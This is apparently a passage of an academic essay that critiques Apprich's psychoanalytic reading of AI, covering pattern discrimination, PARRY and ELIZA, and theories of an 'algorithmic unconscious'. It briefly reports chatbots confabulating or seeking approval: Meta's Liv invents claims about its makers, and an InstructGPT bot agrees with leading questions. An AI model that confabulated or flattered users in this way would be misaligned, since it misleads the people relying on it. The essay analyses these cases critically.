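In *The Paranoid Machine* (2020), Apprich connects paranoia with hidden labour. He cites the media theorist Wendy Chun, who argues that paranoia increases as visibility decreases, and that it responds to a power that seems inadequate rather than all-seeing. Machine learning depends on equipment and outsourced workers that its users rarely see. Apprich thinks this makes users feel at its mercy but also doubt its supposed omnipotence. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people become less suspicious when they learn about the workers.

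Chun also calls paranoia an "information-processing technique", a phrase that Apprich (2017) had already used in *Daten, Wahn, Sinn*. A person overwhelmed by information may find it easier to believe in a plot than to have no idea what is going on. Paranoia is then an attempt at self-healing, because it puts the world back in order.

The 2020 essay contains five theses:

1. Media theory is itself drawn to paranoid ways of knowing, because people who learn about the world through media can always suspect that the media distort it.
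2. Paranoia can help people examine machine learning, network analysis and big data.
3. Sorting data is an ethical problem, because it can bring back old forms of discrimination.
4. Social media weaken the shared frame of reference that politics needs, and encourage rivalries in which love easily turns into hate.
5. Art may help people find their bearings when everything seems connected to everything else.

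In the second thesis, Apprich objects to calling algorithms "black boxes" and leaving it at that, since researchers have documented the methods well. Suspicion gives people a reason to look behind the surface, where he expects them to find, as in "Secret Agents", the symbolic order that machines share with humans. He is right that the methods are public, but knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't explain why it turned down a particular loan application.

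Apprich adds that machines can become paranoid themselves, citing Google's DeepDream as an example. The program repeatedly alters a photograph to strengthen whatever patterns an image network detects in it, so a cloud that looks slightly like a dog ends up covered in dogs. In his chapter of *Pattern Discrimination*, a 2018 book with Chun, Florian Cramer and Hito Steyerl, he writes that the network overidentifies with its training set and thereby reveals how it works. The images do show what a network has learned to detect. But engineers produce the exaggeration on purpose, and unlike a paranoid person, the network has no belief to defend against the evidence.

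The third thesis is about pattern discrimination, which Apprich defines as imposing identities on data to filter information from them. In the book, Steyerl gives the example of consultants who studied the guests of a luxury hotel chain and found many seventeen-year-olds from a wealthy Middle Eastern country. They dismissed these records as errors until someone discovered that they were correct. The consultants had used their idea of a likely guest to decide what counted as information.

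Apprich argues that such criteria are increasingly hidden in code and in the internal rules of large companies, and that filters bring back divisions of class, race and gender even when nobody enters these categories. A program can use postcodes or shopping habits instead. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for a loan. In the north of the city, 800 of the applicants are white and 200 are Black, while in the south 200 are white and 800 are Black. A program that ignores race approves 70 percent of applicants in the north and 40 percent in the south. It therefore approves 64 percent of white applicants (560 + 80 = 640) but only 46 percent of Black applicants (140 + 320 = 460).

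Apprich then asks how anyone can discriminate between data without being discriminatory, a question he calls "somehow impossible". The loan example suggests that people can at least measure discrimination by counting approvals for each group. This doesn't require psychoanalysis, but someone has to suspect discrimination and ask for the figures.

### Paranoid and paranoiac

Lacan held that all human knowledge is "paranoiac", because people learn what matters through rivalry with others. For example, a toddler ignores a toy truck until another child picks it up, and then wants to know everything about it. Paranoiac knowledge in this sense is not a disorder. The word "paranoid" is narrower, and describes things like a man's certainty that his neighbours are sending him threats through their car number plates, or a style of research that always looks for a hidden enemy.

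Apprich insists on the distinction, but it isn't enough to determine which suspicions are justified. He writes that no appeal to a superior truth can settle the relation between knowledge and paranoia, and that paranoiac knowledge produces different interpretations of reality instead of a universal one. Yet he also says that people who deny climate change hold their views "despite indisputable evidence to the contrary". He needs a standard of evidence to distinguish his suspicion of technology companies from their suspicion of climate scientists, and Lacan's theory doesn't provide one.

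### PARRY meets ELIZA

"Die Maschine auf der Couch" contains the most concrete case of a paranoid machine, the program PARRY. Joseph Weizenbaum had written the conversation program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA's script DOCTOR imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in the user's sentence and turning the sentence into a question, which required no knowledge of the world. A few years later, Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford wrote PARRY, which simulated a patient, a 28-year-old man with a gambling problem who believed that the betting mafia was after him.

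PARRY searched each message for open or hidden signs of ill will. When it found one, it raised its scores for fear, anger or mistrust, which influenced whether the next reply was cooperative, evasive or hostile. Certain words also led it back to its delusion, so an innocent question about horses could bring up crooked bookmakers and eventually the mafia.

Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) said they would consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists could not distinguish it from a patient in a diagnostic interview. Colby and Hilf (1972) then asked psychiatrists to tell the two apart from transcripts, and they did about as well as if they had guessed. The test was easier to pass than it sounds because the program's failures to understand could be mistaken for symptoms. Paranoid patients may also misread questions, refuse to answer and keep returning to one subject.

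On 18 September 1972 the two programs exchanged messages, and Cerf (1973) published the transcript as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*. Apprich places the exchange at a computer conference, but that conference took place in October. When PARRY wrote that DOCTOR had "a one-track mind", DOCTOR turned this into a question, and PARRY replied, "I used to go to the track every week." The word "track" had apparently triggered its racing stories. Later PARRY called DOCTOR's repetitions ridiculous.

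Apprich reads PARRY's fear of the mafia as an expression of the modern self, which thinks it is independent but always depends on others. He says this dependence leads to conflicts like the one in the transcript. When communication breaks down, he argues, symbols begin to speak for themselves. He considers such misunderstanding normal for computational intelligence, including today's voice assistants.

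The "track" reply illustrates the point about symbols well, because it follows the form of a word and ignores its meaning. The broader conclusions don't follow. DOCTOR repeated itself because it had few other methods, and PARRY's irritation came from rules that Colby's team had written. Two keyword programs from 1972 also can't show how systems that now take a whole conversation into account normally behave. The case better supports another of Apprich's observations, that PARRY contained the assumptions of American psychiatry in the early 1970s, since its complaints about the mafia came largely from Colby.

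### What does exposure achieve?

Apprich takes the main objection to his project from the literary theorist Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick. She asked why anyone should bother exposing the tricks of power in the United States, where by her figures 40 percent of young Black men were already caught up in the penal system. People could see the injustice and accepted it. Apprich concedes that her objection also applies to digital technology. He writes that bestsellers have explained how platforms and algorithms work, but "no one seems to care".

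Apprich replies that people should care, because users who want only the "best" results for themselves destroy their chance of connecting with one another. Exposure must therefore lead to what Sedgwick called "reparative" practice, work that heals the damage. This answers the charge that exposure is useless on its own, but Apprich says little about what repair would involve beyond redesigning media so that people pay more attention to each other.

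In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany study conditions in their own workplaces and publish the results as comics, podcasts and documentaries. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that the people behind AI are still exploited and invisible, eight years after Apprich's article. A new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect them across countries and support them in labour disputes.

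## How have Apprich and other scholars developed or disputed the argument?

### Who cites "Secret Agents"?

In *The Subject of AI* (2025), Black and Johanssen use Lacan to study how people deal with chatbots. They cite a 2018 work by Apprich, presumably "Secret Agents", along with four other authors or teams, to support the general statement that psychoanalytic approaches examine what AI reveals about being human and what ideas about people its developers have built into it. They treat Apprich as a contributor to the field but don't take up his arguments about symbols or labour in that passage.

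Other scholars have similar ideas without citing Apprich. Boisnard's *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026), for example, argues that language models have an unconscious that comes from their technical design. This seems close to Apprich's technological unconscious, but both men could have developed the idea from Freud and Lacan.

### "Errant Intelligence"

Apprich continued his work on paranoia in an issue of the journal *Discourse* that he edited with Joshua Neves. *Introduction: Paranoia and New Attentional Forms* (Apprich and Neves, 2023) connects paranoia with attention. Apprich returned to AI as a whole in *Errant Intelligence: A Media Theory of Machine Learning*, which Routledge published on 8 June 2026. Its four chapters are about dancing with machines, talking to them, dreaming of them and learning from them.

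Much of the 2018 article remains in the book. Routledge's description mentions the attack on biological explanations, the technological unconscious, hidden labour and the collective character of intelligence. In the conclusion, Apprich extends the argument about symbols to large language models. He argues that because these models run on logic gates, the circuits that combine ones and zeros, and on Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false, machine learning "is still bound to its symbolic prehistory".

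Like the argument from code in "Secret Agents", this argument doesn't show that what a network learns is symbolic. Apprich doesn't need it for language models, because they learn from text, which consists of human signs.

Apprich also makes a better, historical argument that the resemblance between brains and microprocessors began in logic. People compare the two, and so see AI as biological, because McCulloch and Pitts had first treated neurons as logic gates. The comparison could still turn out to be useful, whatever its origin. Apprich wants people to work through the abstract side of computing until they stop imagining machine intelligence as a living thing, though he adds that he doesn't want to go back to symbolic AI.

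The book's main additions concern paradox and error. Apprich writes that the Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer with which Turing defined computation in 1936, inherits the paradoxes of logic. Turing used it to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it stops, and would stop if H predicted that it runs forever. H would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931, that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

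Apprich infers from the incompleteness of axiomatic systems that all knowledge is incomplete. That doesn't follow, because Gödel's theorem is about formal axioms. A doctor's knowledge of a new virus, for example, is incomplete because nobody has done the studies yet. The paradoxes also don't explain the usual mistakes of language models. A model makes up a book title because those words are likely to follow the question, and this doesn't require any program to predict its own behaviour.

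The book's claim about error is easier to accept. "Secret Agents" treats networks' errors mostly as a way for prejudice to get in. According to Routledge, *Errant Intelligence* treats deviations and "errant behaviour" as fundamental to discovering new knowledge. A mistake can certainly teach people something about the machine, as the dogs in DeepDream's clouds did. But to learn something about the world from it, they also need a way to tell good deviations from bad ones. A strange move by a chess program may be brilliant or a blunder, and its strangeness alone doesn't show which. Unless the discoveries belong to the people who study the mistakes, the claim is also hard to reconcile with Pasquinelli's view, which Apprich borrowed in 2018, that networks can't invent radically new categories.

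### Whose unconscious is it?

The philosopher Luca Possati wrote an article (2020) and a book (2021) about the "algorithmic unconscious". In Boisnard's account, Possati thinks developers put their own conflicts, cultural biases and blind spots into the systems they design. The mechanism is projective identification, in which people place part of themselves in someone or something else and then respond to it as if it belonged there. For example, an engineer who dreads giving offence might design an assistant that constantly apologises, and then find it irritatingly timid. Black and Johanssen describe Possati's idea somewhat differently, as a new unconscious that emerges in the relation between AI and people.

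Projection may explain an assistant's manner, but it is less useful for explaining the prejudices that Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe. The association of men with careers came from web pages written by a vast number of people, and a different team of programmers would have got much the same result from the same pages. Apprich's emphasis on language fits this case better than Possati's emphasis on developers.

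Liam Magee, Vanicka Arora and Luke Munn went further in 2023 and treated language models as "automated subjects". They built chatbots on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and interviewed them. In one interview, which Black and Johanssen reprint, the interviewer asked a bot called Maria to confirm that it would never keep secrets. It did, and also agreed that secrets always come out and that it would tell the truth even if this harmed someone "a little".

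Magee, Arora and Munn concluded that such a bot wants nothing until a person turns up, and then seeks that person's approval. Behind the particular user they saw an abstract customer whom the bot has to assist, and they had some difficulty shifting the bot away from this default. They also compared the model's weights to repression, because they favour some paths through language over others.

The interview is weak evidence of a desire for approval, because every question suggested its own answer and Maria's replies mostly repeated the question's wording. An obvious check would be to ask the opposite questions ("You would keep a secret to protect someone, wouldn't you?"). If the bot agreed with those as well, a tendency to agree would explain both results. The comparison with repression is also loose. A model that gives "dog" a 60 percent probability as the next word and "wolf" 5 percent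 will usually produce "dog", but "wolf" isn't hidden, since anyone running the model can print the full list of probabilities.

Black and Johanssen object that this approach leaves out what makes a human subject. Unlike a chatbot, a person is born into language, which Lacan considered traumatic, and is shaped by early relationships and repressed conflicts. They also think that Magee, Arora and Munn mix up two senses of Lacan's "Other", using the word sometimes for the human user and sometimes for the authority of the network's weights.

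They propose to study the relation between user and chatbot instead. Their main concept is the big Other, Lacan's name for the authority that people imagine behind language and social rules. On this view, someone who swears at a computer in an empty room is still addressing the big Other. People are drawn to put ChatGPT in this position because it offers a blank box for any question and always answers. Users then treat it as a "subject supposed to know", the way patients treat an analyst who they think already understands their suffering.

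One of their examples is Liv, a chatbot that Meta presented as a Black, queer person. Liv told the journalist Karen Attiah that the team behind it was mostly white and male and included no people of colour, and it had told another user that it had Italian American roots. Black and Johanssen think both Attiah and the chatbot were trying to work out what the other wanted. Apprich's question "Who speaks?" also applies here, because a chatbot can produce what reads like a confession about its makers without any information about who they are.

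Black and Johanssen also asked ChatGPT why it pretended to be human. It replied that it had no consciousness and so couldn't pretend. When pressed, it said that its human-like style made users more comfortable and more likely to return. They count this as the more ethical kind of exchange, because the chatbot turns down the role of an all-knowing authority, as a good analyst would. But one conversation can't show that ChatGPT generally does this, and OpenAI can change such replies by retraining the model. Black and Johanssen conclude that chatbots can't yet make it clear enough to users that they are no substitute for a human.

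### Can an algorithm have an unconscious?

Eric Anders raised a different objection to Possati's idea in 2025. According to Boisnard, Anders argues that Lacan's unconscious is indeterminate, with a surplus of meaning that no formal system can exhaust, whereas an algorithm is decidable, a series of steps that anyone can follow in principle. On this view, an algorithm can have an unconscious only in a metaphorical sense.

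In computer science, a question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for the question of whether a program will stop, so Apprich could reply that even formal systems contain something no procedure can settle. But this does little to support his argument about language models, because they calculate the next word in a limited number of steps. A model is therefore decidable in Anders's sense, although someone with the weights could check every multiplication and still not understand why it calls a nurse "she".

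Boisnard accepts that models have no desires and repress nothing in Freud's sense. He argues that they have an unconscious in a structural sense, which requires only that something in the system meets three conditions:

- It has effects without any thought or intention behind them.
- The system can't examine it.
- It shows itself in symptoms.

His best example is tokenization. Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Boisnard took ten sentences, such as "Describe a normal day in Casablanca", and counted the tokens each one needed in English, French, Modern Standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic, which people write in either Arabic or Latin letters. The table gives the average number of tokens per sentence.

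| Language | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| French | 9.3 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Moroccan Arabic, Latin letters | 13.2 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Moroccan Arabic, Arabic letters | 11.3 | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 11.5 | 31.8 | 33.1 |

With Mistral, a sentence in Modern Standard Arabic takes almost four times as many tokens as the same sentence in English. Each token adds to the computing cost, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so Arabic speakers pay more and can fit in less text. This disparity can arise without anyone intending it, because a tokenizer trained on mostly English text will have whole English words in its vocabulary and will break up many Arabic ones.

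Boisnard also holds that this fragmentation distorts how models weigh words, and that models push Moroccan Arabic towards the standard language. He cites other researchers for this, because counting tokens can't show it. Judging by the table, the bias seems to depend more on people than he suggests. The ratio of Modern Standard Arabic to English is 1.6 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Mistral, so engineers' decisions about vocabulary and training text make a large difference, even if they weren't thinking about Arabic.

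Boisnard's three conditions are too easy to meet. A bathroom scale with a worn spring reads two kilograms too high. The spring has no intentions, the scale can't inspect it, and the wrong weight is the symptom, so by his definition the scale has an unconscious. He could also require the system to work with language, which would rule out the scale and bring him closer to Lacan and Apprich.

He also claims that a model can't change its biases by reflecting on them, and that its unconscious is therefore "without cure". This is true of tokenization, because reasoning doesn't change the model's vocabulary. The claim is doubtful for stereotypes, given how much reasoning reduced Claude's scores in Apsel and Jones's test.

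### Which objections affect Apprich?

Most of these objections concern the passage in "Secret Agents" where Apprich compares machines with children and asks whether networks might develop a psychic apparatus. Black and Johanssen's objection to Magee, Arora and Munn also applies here, because a child wants food and comfort long before she can speak. In Freud's model these wants belong to the id, and a network has nothing like it. Boisnard, following Possati, compares safety training to a super-ego because it teaches a model what not to say. But safety training only makes some answers less likely, whereas Freud's super-ego holds back drives.

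Anders's objection doesn't apply to the technological unconscious, which concerns influences on people and so doesn't require a machine with a mind. But Apprich is open to it when he describes errors as unconscious effects of networks "trying to make sense of the world around them". Here he attributes an effort to the network, and he would have to explain what makes that effort more than a calculation.

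None of this affects the argument about labour, because people labelled ImageNet's pictures even if Anders is right that no algorithm could ever have an unconscious. Apprich's argument also adds something missing from Black and Johanssen's account. They describe ChatGPT as a product of its developers and users, but leave out the workers who rate answers and label data, who also influence a chatbot's answers.

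### Can anyone test psychoanalytic claims?

A more general objection is that psychoanalysis can explain whatever happens. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who risks his life to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards something socially valuable. If the theory fits both men, neither is evidence for it.

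Black and Johanssen run into this problem with ChatGPT's mistakes. They say that the chatbot embodies the big Other because it appears to know everything, but also that its errors make it a proper embodiment, because Lacan thought the Other always lacks something. It is hard to see what ChatGPT could do that would count against the comparison.

One reply is that some psychoanalytic claims are testable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, himself a severe critic of Freud, made this point against Popper using Freud's claim that repressed homosexual love causes paranoia. If Freud was right, Grünbaum argued, paranoia should become rarer as societies become more tolerant of homosexuality, because fewer people would need to repress it. Researchers can check whether this happens, so Freud's claim could be shown to be false.

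Another reply is to build a psychoanalytic idea into a program and test what changes without it. Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoAgent*, tried this with the idea that emotionally charged memories influence people more than neutral ones. Their program stores facts and feelings separately and scores each emotional memory for intensity. In a conflict, such as a quarrel over an unpaid electricity bill, it finds the 30 emotional memories closest in topic and passes the 10 most intense to a language model. The researchers had marked 10 memories in each of three scenarios as crucial to the conflict. The program retrieved an average of 9.3 of these 10, compared with 5 when it selected by topic alone.

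This shows that the added part affects what the program remembers. It is less clear whether it improves the program's behaviour. Five people who didn't know which version they were judging gave the full program an average of 4.76 out of 5 and gave 4.62 to the version without intensity scores, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Amanlou and colleagues also say they aren't testing psychoanalysis as a theory of the mind. They describe its scientific status as contested and use words like "id" and "repression" only as analogies, so a success for the program would support ordinary cognitive psychology at least as much as Freud.

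A defender of Apprich could also answer that he is interpreting AI, not offering a theory that predicts experiments. Historians interpret events too, and their readers can still ask whether the facts are right and whether another interpretation explains them better. Readers can check several of Apprich's claims in the same way, by looking up when Google Translate began to use statistics, counting a network's stereotyped associations or finding out who labelled its images.

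His claim that networks get their categories from human language could also be tested if he said what would count against it. Suppose a network learned from years of unlabelled video, without speech or writing, and sorted animals into much the same groups as people do. That would suggest that some categories come from what animals look like, and that a network can find them without human words. Apprich could reply that people built the cameras and decided where to point them. But if he counted every human decision as part of the symbolic, no network that people build could be a counterexample.
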